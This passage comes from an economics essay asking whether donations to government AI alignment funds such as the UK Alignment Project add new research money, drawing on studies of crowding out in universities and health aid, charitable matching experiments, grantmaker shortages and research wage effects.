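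US public universities offer some evidence because they receive both state money and private gifts. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, followed more than 1,000 public colleges and universities and estimated that state funding fell by 83 cents for each donated dollar. The drop was 71 cents at research universities that grant doctorates, 87 cents at colleges that teach up to master's level, and $1.10 at two-year colleges. Sav compared the overall figure with earlier estimates of 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s. If these estimates are comparable, states' responses have changed a great deal over time, and it would be rash to apply any one of the numbers to another country and another kind of spending.

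Cuts in state funding could also cause donations to rise, rather than the reverse. A college that expects a cut in its state grant has good reason to ask its alumni for money, so donations would rise as public money fell even if no legislator had noticed them. Crowding out could also be hidden, because a popular university in a prosperous state may attract more of both kinds of money. Sav allowed for the business cycle and for changes in state spending priorities, but the effect of a college's own fundraising decisions is harder to rule out. The $1.10 for two-year colleges is also hard to reconcile with the neutrality theory, since a government that wants to spend at least some of a windfall on education should withdraw less than a dollar for each dollar donated.

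State universities resemble a mature research programme, because legislatures fund them every year, can see roughly what donors give, and have many chances to adjust. Governments have no such experience with a new alignment fund, though it could come to look similar after five or ten budgets. Of Sav's figures, the 71 cents for research universities is probably the closest to what would happen with an established fund.

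For charities, by contrast, Garth Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2014) found no evidence that private donations affected government grants, although grants did seem to attract donations. This does not show that the effect is zero. Still, the contrast with universities makes sense, because a state legislature is responsible for its colleges and may look at their whole income, whereas an official awarding a grant to an independent charity may not know or care what donors gave it. Donors who pay alignment researchers directly are closer to the case Heutel studied than donors who pay into a government fund.

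### Foreign aid for health

The most heavily disputed evidence comes from aid to the health services of poorer countries. This aid mixes money from foreign governments, international bodies and private foundations, so researchers can't use it to tell whether recipients treat a foundation's dollar differently from a foreign government's. But they can use it to compare money paid to governments with money paid to other organisations in the same country, a comparison that most studies of donations lack.

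Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They calculated each government's domestic health spending for each year by subtracting the health aid it received from its total health spending. They tested whether domestic spending fell when aid rose, adjusting for national income, the size of the government, debt relief and HIV rates. They did this twice, once with spending figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) and once with figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

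| Change in domestic public health spending per dollar of aid | Aid to governments | Aid to non-governmental bodies |
|---|---|---|
| IMF data | −$0.43 | +$0.58 |
| WHO data | −$0.46 | +$0.69 |
| IMF data, corrected | −$1.01 | +$1.36 |
| WHO data, corrected | −$1.14 | +$1.72 |

The correction accounts for the model's use of last year's spending to predict this year's, in effect adding the changes that carry over into later years. If governments withdraw 43 cents for each dollar of aid, donors must give about $1.75 to raise health spending by $1. If governments withdraw $1.14, no amount of aid will raise health spending. The corrected figures are imprecise, however. The $1.14 estimate has a standard error of 27 cents, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 60 cents to $1.65.

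Oddly, aid to non-governmental bodies was associated with higher public spending, and Lu and colleagues did not identify a mechanism. Perhaps new charity clinics needed public nurses and roads. Donors may also have preferred to work with charities in countries where health spending was rising anyway, in which case the aid did not cause the higher spending.

The underlying data were poor. The WHO figures were missing for 35% of country-years, and for 44% in low-income countries, so the researchers had to estimate them statistically. Where both organisations had figures, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.65. The researchers could trace only $5.7 billion of the $19 billion of health aid in 2006 to particular countries.

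Subtracting reported aid from total government spending can also make domestic spending look too low. Suppose a health ministry's accounts show spending of $100 million. A donor reports giving the government $20 million, but $5 million of it went to contractors and never entered the accounts. Subtracting the full $20 million gives domestic spending of $80 million, when it was really $85 million. The more aid is missing from the accounts, the lower domestic spending appears, even if the government has cut nothing. Lu and colleagues knew about this bias and chose a statistical method partly to counter it.

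The argument came to centre on that method. To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used "instruments", mostly past values of the variables, which stand in for current aid and should not themselves respond to current health spending. A standard test can detect bad instruments, but it becomes weak when too many instruments are used. David Roodman, who wrote a popular program for this kind of analysis, reported in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012) that he made two small corrections and then reduced the number of instruments. As he removed instruments, the remaining ones began to fail the test.

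Roodman accepted that the correlation might be real but doubted that aid had caused it, because governments that spend little on health may attract more aid. He also pointed out that if health aid were completely fungible, the large American programme for HIV treatment abroad would not have put any patients on treatment. This is a good argument against a figure of $1 or more, but it doesn't rule out 46 cents.

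Batniji and Bendavid separately criticized the study in a May 2012 essay, arguing that a few extreme data points had produced its result. In the Center for Global Development's *The Health Aid Fungibility Debate* (2012), Roodman showed that their own table contradicted them. Removing the suspect data barely changed the estimates, which weakened because Batniji and Bendavid had switched to a different and, in his view, worse statistical method. They retracted the essay the next month because of errors in their choice of model and their reporting, according to the notice above Stanford CDDRL's *Stanford study shows no evidence that international health aid is wasted* (2012).

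By 2013 the two sides were closer than this history suggests. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, still held in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* (2013) that displacement happened on average. They conceded that nobody knew where it was greatest or what governments did with the money. Batniji and Bendavid accepted the average association but stressed that as aid rose, domestic health spending fell in some countries, stayed level in others and rose in a few. They also cited another estimate, which put displacement in low-income countries at only 14 cents per dollar of aid.

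They suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that the design of the aid might explain some of this variation. Governments may be more likely to withdraw their money when aid pays for something they already fund than when it extends a programme. This fits the neutrality model well, since a government can only withdraw money that it would otherwise have spent.

### Newer evidence, and money that officials never handle

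Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019, counting Gates Foundation grants together with official aid. A 1% rise in health aid through the public sector was associated with a 0.026% fall in domestic government health spending, relative to GDP, the following year. They describe this fall as modest and considerably smaller than earlier findings.

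The effect looks larger in cents per dollar. In the sample, health aid through the public sector averaged 0.36% of GDP, while governments' own health spending averaged 2.2%, about six times as much. At those averages, a 0.026% fall in government spending for every 1% rise in aid means governments spend roughly 16 cents less for each extra dollar of aid. Spending in one year also strongly predicted spending in the next, so the effect could build up to around 50 cents over time. This conversion is rough because countries received very different amounts of aid, but it suggests that the new result is closer to the lower estimates of Lu and colleagues than it appears in percentage terms.

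The evidence is fragile, though. The result barely passed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared when the researchers used fewer past values as instruments. They also found no displacement when they measured spending per person rather than as a share of GDP.

Federspiel and Borghi found that government spending fell one and two years after the aid arrived, but not in the same year, as we would expect if ministries had already fixed their budgets. They found no fall when donors paid charities or private organisations. Several earlier studies also found displacement only when the money went through the government, perhaps because finance ministries can't adjust to aid they don't see. Money that CIFAR or an outside administrator pays directly to researchers may therefore be less likely to displace government spending than a gift to the agency. The difference would be smaller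 in the Alignment Project, where the Institute helps to run the competition and knows who is funding what.

Requiring a government to contribute doesn't guarantee that aid adds to its spending either. Donors to Senegal's health programmes often set this condition, and *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* reports that one donor asked the government for at least 25% of the amount the donor provided. Some officials there denied that aid replaced public money, while others believed that it did. Both groups could be right about different budgets, since a ministry can meet a donor's condition in one programme by taking money from another.

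It is also unclear whether governments restore their spending when the donor leaves. Haakenstad, Moses and colleagues, in *How does domestic HIV/AIDS financing respond to declines in development assistance*, note that public funds do not necessarily fill the gap when aid falls. If the same is true of alignment funding, a temporary gift could reduce total spending in the long run. Suppose a government spends £15 million a year on alignment, a donor adds £12 million a year for two years, and the government withdraws 46p for each pound donated. Total spending rises by £6.48 million a year while the donor pays. If the government then keeps its spending at the lower level, the field loses £5.52 million a year compared with what it had before the gift, and the total loss exceeds the earlier gain in the third year after the donor leaves.

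### From these cases to a small research fund

Health aid is large enough to matter to a finance ministry. In low-income sub-Saharan Africa in 2006, governments spent only 2 to 2.3 times as much of their own money on health as they received in aid. A gift of £5.6 million is tiny relative to the British government's budget, so the Treasury is unlikely to adjust anything because of it. The officials who run the fund will notice the gift, but they have chosen to work on AI safety and would probably rather support another project than return government money. This is a good reason to expect a lower g than in the studies of health or universities, at least while those officials control the budget.

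Governments, however, have to provide hospitals and colleges whether or not donors help, while nothing obliges them to fund alignment research. In a tight year, a minister could argue that rich technology companies should pay instead of taxpayers, and the whole programme could be cut. But without the partners, the programme might never have existed. The plausible range for g is therefore wider than in the established cases, and extends below zero.

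Within that range, the 71 cents found at American research universities is a reasonable pessimistic estimate for a fund that has become routine. The 16 cents found in health aid is a reasonable estimate for the year after a gift.

In the earlier example, where half of the gift would have gone to alignment anyway and other donors added 10p per pound, the gift raises total spending on alignment only if g is below 0.6. Each pound given adds 44p to the total if g is 0.16, but reduces it by 11p if g is 0.71.

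## Whether joint funding draws in other donors or diverts them

Even if a government leaves its own budget alone, a gift to its alignment fund may add nothing. The donor might have spent the money on alignment anyway (d in the accounting formula), and the gift might change what other donors do (e). Fundraisers tend to talk about e because they hope one large gift will bring in others. Economists have measured this effect fairly well for households that receive letters from charities. For alignment research, d probably matters more, because private donors now have far more money for AI safety than the joint funds do.

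### Letters to 50,000 past donors

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which a liberal civil liberties group in the United States wrote to 50,083 previous donors in August 2005. A third of them, chosen at random, got the group's ordinary letter. The rest got a letter that also said a fellow member would match their gift with $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar they gave. The offers were genuine, and the matching donors had made their money conditional on other people's gifts.

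The letters that offered a match raised 19% more than the ordinary letter, not counting the matching money. Nearly all of the increase came from more people giving. 2.2% of recipients gave, compared with 1.8% in the control group, while the average gift stayed at about $45. Offering to match each dollar with $2 or $3 instead of $1 made no significant difference.

These results give a value of e for each offer:

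| Offer | Other donors gave, per letter | Matching donor paid, per letter | Extra from other donors per matching dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | $0.81 | nil | – |
| $1 per dollar | $0.94 | $0.94 | 13 cents |
| $2 per dollar | $1.03 | $2.05 | 10 cents |
| $3 per dollar | $0.94 | $2.81 | 4 cents |

A $3 match cost the matching donor three times as much as a $1 match and got the same response. The estimates are rough, since the averages for the three offers have standard errors of 8 or 9 cents a letter, but they are all far from the dollar-for-dollar effect that fundraisers imply.

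The response also varied by state. The same matching offer increased the amount raised per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but made little difference in states that had voted for John Kerry. Karlan and List suggest that people's political surroundings affect how they respond to a match.

Karlan and List counted only gifts that arrived within a month, so some donors may simply have given sooner than planned. They cite Stephan Meier's experiment with students in Zurich, in which those offered a match gave less in the long run than those who were not. In *Small matches and charitable giving* (2011), Karlan, List and Shafir sent letters to nearly 20,000 past donors of another charity and found only weak evidence that matching worked. Active supporters tended to respond, but people who had stopped giving either ignored the match or gave less because of it.

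### The price and the signal

A match might raise giving because it lowers the price of helping. With a dollar-for-dollar match, a donor pays 50 cents for each $1 the charity receives. The match might also be a signal of quality, because readers learn that someone with a lot of money, who has perhaps looked into the charity carefully, thinks it deserves support. Karlan and List's experiment could not separate these explanations, because the ordinary letter mentioned neither a match nor a large donor.

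Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, tested the effect of announcing a large gift separately from the effect of matching donations. In June 2006, the Bavarian State Opera sent letters asking recent ticket buyers to support a music project for disadvantaged children. One group's letter did not mention a large donor. A second group's letter said that a donor had already committed €60,000. The other two groups' letters said that the same donor would add either 50 cents or €1 to every euro given, up to a total of €60,000.

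| Letter | Average gift | Amount the project received per gift | Gifts per 1,000 letters, without the large donor's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large donor | €74 | €74 | about €2,700 |
| €60,000 already committed | €132 | €132 | about €4,600 |
| 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 | about €4,200 |
| €1 per euro | €92 | €185 | about €3,900 |

The announcement of the €60,000 nearly doubled the average gift through its signal alone, since it left the price of giving unchanged. The matching offers sent the same signal and also lowered the price, yet people gave less than they did after the announcement alone. With a match, a reader who would have given €132 could give €92 instead, and the project would receive €185.

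Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity should announce a large gift rather than use it as a match, if the donor allows it. The charity also keeps the full €60,000 this way, whereas a matching donor pays only as much as other people's gifts earn. If the donor insists on a match, accepting is still better for the charity than refusing.

The announcement's advantage looks smaller in the last column of the table than in the average gift, because slightly more people responded to the matching letters (about 4.2%, compared with 3.5%). In *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015) modelled donors' choices in the opera campaign, and their simulations also favoured the announcement. But *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, a review of matching experiments by Epperson and Reif (2019), reports that the difference in total giving between the announcement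 and the matches was not statistically significant.

Epperson and Reif found that a match usually raises other people's giving, or at least does not lower it, compared with a letter that mentions no large donor. No field experiment had found that matching at more than a dollar for a dollar raised overall giving further. Results comparing a match with an announced gift were mixed. In one later experiment, a full match brought in slightly more money than announcing the gift because more people gave, even though the average gift was 24% smaller.

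Matching may also work less well when a charity has a fixed target, because the matching money leaves less for everyone else to raise. Epperson and Reif describe a laboratory experiment in which this made people give less, and a mailing for an American environmental group in which giving was about 10% lower with a match, though nobody tested whether the difference was due to chance. An alignment fund with a set budget could have the same problem, since donors who think £27 million is enough have less reason to give once a company has provided part of it.

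### From households to foundations

A foundation deciding whether to join a government fund is in a very different position from someone opening a fundraising letter. Karlan and List excluded anyone who had previously given the group more than $1,000, and Huck and Rasul removed companies from their mailing list. Even among the remaining small donors, Karlan and List found that the match worked better on people whose past gifts were below the median of $35.

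Part of the difference is that the match in the American mailing mostly persuaded people to give who would otherwise have given nothing, while a foundation that works on AI safety has usually settled how much it will give and is choosing between recipients. A joint fund can therefore attract more money from foundations without increasing their total giving. This would look like a success in the experiments, which recorded gifts to one charity but not what the same people gave elsewhere. Epperson and Reif say that competition between fundraisers needs more research.

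The signal could be weaker or stronger for a foundation, depending on its expertise. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder in AI safety, has its own specialists and can judge a research proposal without relying on another funder's decision. A foundation with two staff members might learn a lot from a government institute's decision to back a field. The Alignment Project also gave its backers direct information about proposals, because they could read and score the applications. If a backer liked a proposal that missed the final 60, it could fund the project separately. Such grants would be additional funding caused by the joint fund, but they would not appear in its £27 million total.

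Foundations also watch each other's giving in a way that households cannot. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the staff of Coefficient Giving can each find out which groups the other supports. If one pays for a laboratory, the other can save its money, much as the ministry does in the neutrality result. The average response of household donors to a match may be 10 cents in the dollar, but an average is not useful for a handful of foundations, because a single one could make e strongly positive or negative.

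The Alignment Project's history doesn't settle the matter. Six more backers joined in February 2026, possibly in response to the signal sent by the first group. But the Institute announced them together, so they could not have been responding to public news of OpenAI's £5.6 million, though they may have known about it privately. It is equally possible that each decided to join after seeing how many good applications had arrived, in which case OpenAI's gift had no effect on the others.

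### When public money comes first

Several economists have studied whether government funding for science attracts private money. Their research is relevant to the British government's claim to have attracted private backers, but it does not show whether the reverse effect occurs, with governments cutting their spending when donors pay.

Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, studied American universities that grant doctorates. They compared changes in funding within each field at each university, so that a permanently famous physics department would not distort the results. They then used earlier levels of funding to predict the current ones, in order to separate the effect of federal money from the effect of other funders' money on it. A 1% rise in federal research funding was associated with these increases:

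- 0.41% in funding from non-profit organisations
- 0.47% in funding from industry
- 0.22% in funding from state and local governments.

These percentages apply to philanthropic funding, which is much smaller than federal funding. Michele Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that in 2023 philanthropy provided $24.2 billion for research at American universities and non-profit institutions, compared with $58.6 billion from the federal government. At that ratio, a 0.41% rise in philanthropy for each 1% rise in federal money is about 17 cents for each additional federal dollar. The true figure is probably lower, because the $24.2 billion includes income from old endowments and money for institutes outside the universities, which the estimate should exclude.

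If the same rate applied in Britain, £10 million of the government's own money in the Alignment Project would have drawn in about £1.7 million from philanthropists. Something else would have to explain the rest of their contributions.

Even 17 cents may overstate the causal effect. A university that hires a brilliant group of biologists will attract money from federal agencies and foundations at the same time, and its earlier funding may reflect the same reputation. The relationship has also changed over time. While the budget of the US National Institutes of Health was doubling between 1998 and 2003, other funders' money rose with it. Afterward, the two sources became partial substitutes at the universities that do the most research.

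Private donors have their own interests too. Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, found that philanthropy provided almost 30% of annual research funds at leading universities and strongly favored medical research that could lead to treatments. Public money for a field those donors don't care about is unlikely to change their minds. A government that starts funding alignment research can expect to attract donors who already worry about AI, and they are also the most likely to have funded the research anyway.

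### Public offers to match private gifts

Governments can make matching offers themselves. England did so for donations to universities between 2008 and 2011, and the UK Research Partnership Investment Fund pays for university research facilities on condition that private partners pay too. An evaluator can easily count the private money that arrives under such a scheme. To know how much the scheme added, the evaluator would also have to find out which gifts donors brought forward from later years, moved from other causes or had promised before the scheme began.

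The obvious danger of joint funding is that it diverts money donors already give to alignment research. If a foundation that gives £2 million a year directly to alignment groups moves that money to a ministry's matched fund, only the ministry's matching £2 million is new.

As a partial remedy, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, on the website of the economist Steffen Huck, recommends matching only the gifts above a threshold, which the charity can set just above what each donor gave last time. The ministry would have to base the threshold on the foundation's total giving to alignment, since the foundation had never given to the ministry's fund. The foundation would then have to spend £3 million on the field to earn a match on £1 million. The ministry would need to know what the foundation gives elsewhere and agree with it on what counts as alignment research, so this approach would suit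 a few large foundations better than many small donors.

The same page reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where donors were poorer and more sensitive to price. Foundations with more money than they can spend are much richer and much less sensitive to price.

### The private money available in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public list of private funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which its compiler updates as new figures appear. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information. The figures cover AI safety in general, including policy work, protection against misuse and the training of new researchers, so only part of the money pays for alignment research.

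| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | nil | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

The 2026 column adds up to $1.75 billion. Some of this may be double counting, since these organisations sometimes finance one another's programmes. Some of the forecasts are also weak. For example, the compiler reached Longview's $350 million by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is estimated from $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its budget should be kept separate from the company's gift to the Alignment Project.

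The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone spent on AI safety in 2025 and about 2% of the total projected for 2026 in the table. The joint funds are small additions to a field funded mostly by private money, unlike most of American science, where philanthropists supplement a much larger public budget.

It is easy to see what two of the Alignment Project's backers might otherwise have funded. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs its own grant programme for academic research on AI safety, which made 27 grants in 2025. If its contribution to the Alignment Project came from that programme's budget, the money would have paid for similar research at similar universities, and d is close to 1. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes quick grants in AI safety and has raised about $30 million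 over three years, all for this purpose, so any pound it gives the Alignment Project is probably a pound less for another AI safety group. But that pound might have gone to policy work, in which case the gift would increase alignment research and d would be lower, even though AI safety as a whole would have gained no funding.

For a company such as OpenAI, d is harder to guess, because the company has no fixed budget for outside alignment research that an observer could check. But d is probably lower than for a foundation devoted to AI safety, since OpenAI could have spent the £5.6 million on its own business.

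### Money without people to spend it

The case for a high d assumes that a foundation's money would otherwise have reached researchers. Coefficient Giving says much of its money would not, at least not soon. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for its AI teams, lukeprog (2026) wrote that the organisation expected to direct about $1 billion of AI grants from its main donor, Good Ventures, that year. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". The organisation had also closed an open call for proposals so staff could spend more time founding new organisations.

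If that is right, government programmes can supply the assessors that the foundation lacks. Giving £5 million to the Alignment Project takes little of a grantmaker's time, because the Institute's officials and outside reviewers assess the applications. The foundation still makes all the direct grants it would have made otherwise, because those were limited by staff rather than money.

The size of the grants strengthens this argument. Coefficient Giving's $400 million went out in 226 public grants, which averaged nearly $1.8 million. Even if the Alignment Project's first 60 grants used up its whole fund, they would average £450,000, or about $600,000. A grantmaker trying to give away $30 million a year would have to approve 50 grants of that size, and would do better to look for larger ones. A foundation short of staff is therefore most likely to neglect small grants to academics.

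Some readers of the post were not convinced. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why they still needed money if Coefficient Giving had so much. lukeprog replied that such groups might be waiting for a review, trying to rely less on one funder, or able to spend more only on projects below the foundation's standard. Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had one grantmaker for every 28 people working in it, which did not look like a shortage to him. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that the ratio leaves out people who would enter the field if somebody funded them.

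A recruitment post has a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but other evidence also suggests that few people do this work. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number worldwide at 30 to 60. FAR.AI, a research organisation that distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it can consider only people nominated by experts because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications.

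Money that is idle now might still have reached alignment research later, though. For example, a foundation might give £10 million to a government fund in 2026. Without the gift, the money would have stayed in the bank until the foundation hired someone in 2027, who would then have spent it on alignment grants. Over one year, d is 0 and the gift adds £10 million, but over three years, d is 1 and the gift only makes the research happen earlier. Someone who expects AI to change dramatically within a few years may value the earlier start very highly, and lukeprog's post is written in that spirit.

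The delay could also last much longer than a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that new wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and it covers every cause that the newly rich might support. If even 2% of the money went to AI safety, that would add $800 million a year. If money keeps arriving faster than foundations can hire people to spend it, a pound given to a government fund today may not reduce direct grants for many years.

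The same shortage makes it less useful to draw in other donors. If a gift persuades a second foundation to give £1 million to a field with plenty of reviewers, the field gains £1 million of grants. But that money may add very little if it goes to an organisation that has ample funds and overworked staff, at least until the organisation next hires. Drawing in other donors is most valuable when they fund a programme that can assess more proposals.

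### Whose researchers would the donor have missed?

A government's open competition can also reach people a foundation would miss. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications. FAR.AI's programme relies on nominations. Both methods favour researchers already known to someone in the field. An economist or mathematician with no contacts in AI safety could still apply to the Alignment Project.

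Foundations can run open competitions too. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in 2025 in 21 technical research areas, and Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academics. While such calls are open, a researcher who hears about the Alignment Project could also apply to a private funder. The government's competition has the greatest advantage for researchers who trust a public body more than a foundation associated with a particular movement, or whose universities do. Nobody has counted how many of the 60 successful teams were in this position.

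It is also easy to credit outside donors with reaching new people when the British institute reached them. The institute wrote the call, and its name attracted the applicants. The same economists would have seen the competition if the institute had run it with only its own budget. An outside donor brings in new people only by funding applicants who would otherwise have been turned down, or by making the fund large enough to attract people who would not otherwise have applied.

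Passing money through a government panel can also have drawbacks. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* that foundations make American research more willing to take risks than government and business money alone would. Their evidence comes partly from interviews with more than thirty people, many of whom lead institutions that receive philanthropic money, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive. If they are right, a foundation that lets officials choose its grants gives up some of that willingness to take risks. It would also have to accept the government's timetable, which in the Alignment Project meant five months between the deadline for first applications and the announcement of grants, too slow for a fund set up to act quickly.

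The two views of joint funding therefore apply to different donors. Schmidt Sciences already has a programme for academics, and if that programme's budget is fixed, d is close to 1. Coefficient Giving in 2026 is limited more by staff time than by money and tends to make large grants, so its d over the next year might be as low as 0.1. Suppose that for each pound donated, the government withdraws 16p, as in the recent health aid estimate, and other donors add 10p, as in the better results from the American mailing. A pound from a donor with a d of 1 would then reduce spending on alignment by 6p, while a pound from a donor with a d of 0.1 would raise it by 84p. No plausible response from other small donors would make up for that difference.

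## Whether extra money becomes extra alignment research

A gift can raise total spending on alignment but produce little extra research if there are no suitable teams to fund (c in the accounting formula). The Alignment Project doesn't seem to have lacked candidates, since 41 of the 101 shortlisted teams got no funding. OpenAI's claim that its money increased the number of vetted projects in the round is therefore plausible, but the company didn't say by how many.

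### How many more projects

The £12 million added in February 2026 pays for about 27 projects at the average of £450,000 each, and OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12. The fund would have supported 48 projects without OpenAI's money and 33 without any of the new money.

This estimate assumes that all £27 million went to grants in the first round. That was uncertain in February, when the UK government announced a second round for the summer and could have been saving some of the new money for it. By August, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. Some of that was probably computing credits, so the average cash grant may have been well below £450,000.

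The estimate also assumes that the extra projects cost as much as the others. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and outsiders can't tell which projects would have gone unfunded without the new money. But if the other teams would have received the same grants either way, the new money funded between 12 and 45 extra projects. Since no grant exceeded £1 million, the £12 million of new money must have supported at least 12 projects. The original £15 million must likewise have supported at least 15, which leaves at most 45 for the new money.

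| Assumption | Extra projects from OpenAI's £5.6m | Extra projects from all £12m |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra project cost £1m | about 6 | 12 |
| Each extra project cost the average | about 12 | about 27 |
| The other projects cost about £1m each | at most 38 | at most 45 |

The new money may instead have made the grants bigger. With only £15 million, the Institute could have funded the same 60 teams at an average of £250,000. The expansion would then have paid for longer projects or larger teams. That would still be extra research, but OpenAI would be wrong about the number of projects.

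### Teams that would have gone ahead anyway

An extra grant doesn't produce an extra project if the team would have done the same work without it. The UK AI Security Institute described three of its grantees in February, and they probably needed its money to very different degrees:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A grant of at most £1 million may have helped this work go faster or further, but LawZero would hardly have abandoned it otherwise.
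- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way of training AI whose results should be easier to predict. Silverstein had already developed the method with a colleague. The grant pays for tests at a larger scale, including whether the method can steer training towards safer systems.
- Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users and what it should remember or forget. Both economists would have continued to publish without the grant, but perhaps not about alignment.

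It is unknown how many of the rejected teams went ahead anyway. The best evidence on what happens to rejected researchers comes from American medicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores proposals and funds the better ones. The last project to win a grant and the first to miss out should be about equally good, so any later difference between the two teams is probably due to the money. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* reports that Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared projects near the funding line in this way to account for differences in quality.

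In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. They found that winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute the small effect to researchers competing in a market with many funders, where those who don't win an NIH grant find money elsewhere.

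This comparison is useful for judging OpenAI's gift, because a late contribution to a fund pays for projects near the funding cutoff. But the comparison doesn't show that $1.7 million buys only one paper. When the NIH funds a researcher whom a foundation would otherwise have supported, the foundation can support another project, and comparing two researchers doesn't count it. A grant may therefore add much more to research as a whole than to the winner's own output.

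The number of papers is also the wrong measure for an alignment fund. An economist whose application is rejected might write as many papers as one who is funded, but all of them about auctions. Comparing their paper counts would suggest that the grant had no effect, even though it led to all of the funded economist's alignment research.

Studies of other grant programmes disagree widely. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for Russian medical grants and found no difference in later publications or citations. It also cites a physics programme in which winners published six more papers than rejected applicants, and notes that no study has awarded grants at random. Some of these results could therefore come from differences between the applicants rather than from the money.

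Extra money therefore probably adds most when it goes to newcomers, who would otherwise have worked on something else. Established alignment groups have more sources of funding. For example, Stan reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has a $36 million grant, about as much as the entire Alignment Project. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that it had too few grantmakers. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, they were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for a grant. If he was right, most of the strongest specialists already had funding.

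Suppose OpenAI's money paid for 12 projects, eight by newcomers and four by specialists. If each newcomer had a 10% chance of doing the work without that money and each specialist had a 60% chance, then on average about nine of the 12 projects would not have happened without it. The amount of extra research could be higher if the specialists' other funders spent the money they saved on other alignment research.

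### When money raises pay instead

Even if every grant goes to someone who needs it, extra money can raise pay instead of producing more research when researchers are scarce. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research money goes on salaries, and the number of scientists doesn't grow much when pay rises. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. If those estimates counted all extra spending as extra research, c would be between 0.67 and 0.77.

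He also found that organisations that receive no public money do less research, because they have to pay the higher wages too. Comparing applicants just above and below a funding cutoff can't reveal this, because both groups hire from the same labour market.

The price effect depends on how many more people do alignment research when pay rises. Let η be the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%, and let p be the share of extra money spent on pay.

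1. A 1% rise in pay brings in η% more researchers, so the total pay bill rises by about (1 + η)%.
2. Of each extra pound spent on pay, η/(1 + η) therefore buys more researchers' time, and 1/(1 + η) makes the same time more expensive.
3. If the prices of everything else stay the same, **c = 1 − p/(1 + η)**.

| Response of researchers to pay (η) | c if all the money goes on pay | c if half goes on pay |
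|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The formula assumes that when employers offer new researchers higher pay, they also have to give their existing researchers a raise. This is more realistic for non-profits that compete for the same few specialists than for universities with fixed pay scales. A university that can't find someone at the standard salary is more likely to leave the post empty than to offer more, so the shortage delays the research instead of making it more expensive.

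Goolsbee's results may also be too pessimistic for alignment because he studied American research as a whole. A country can't quickly produce many more physicists, but a small field can hire them from other fields, which then have fewer researchers.

In the longer run, the supply of researchers depends on training. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argues that paying for more research doesn't work well unless the education system produces more scientists in response. University grants have an advantage because they often employ doctoral students and junior researchers who may stay in the field.

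### Recruits from other subjects

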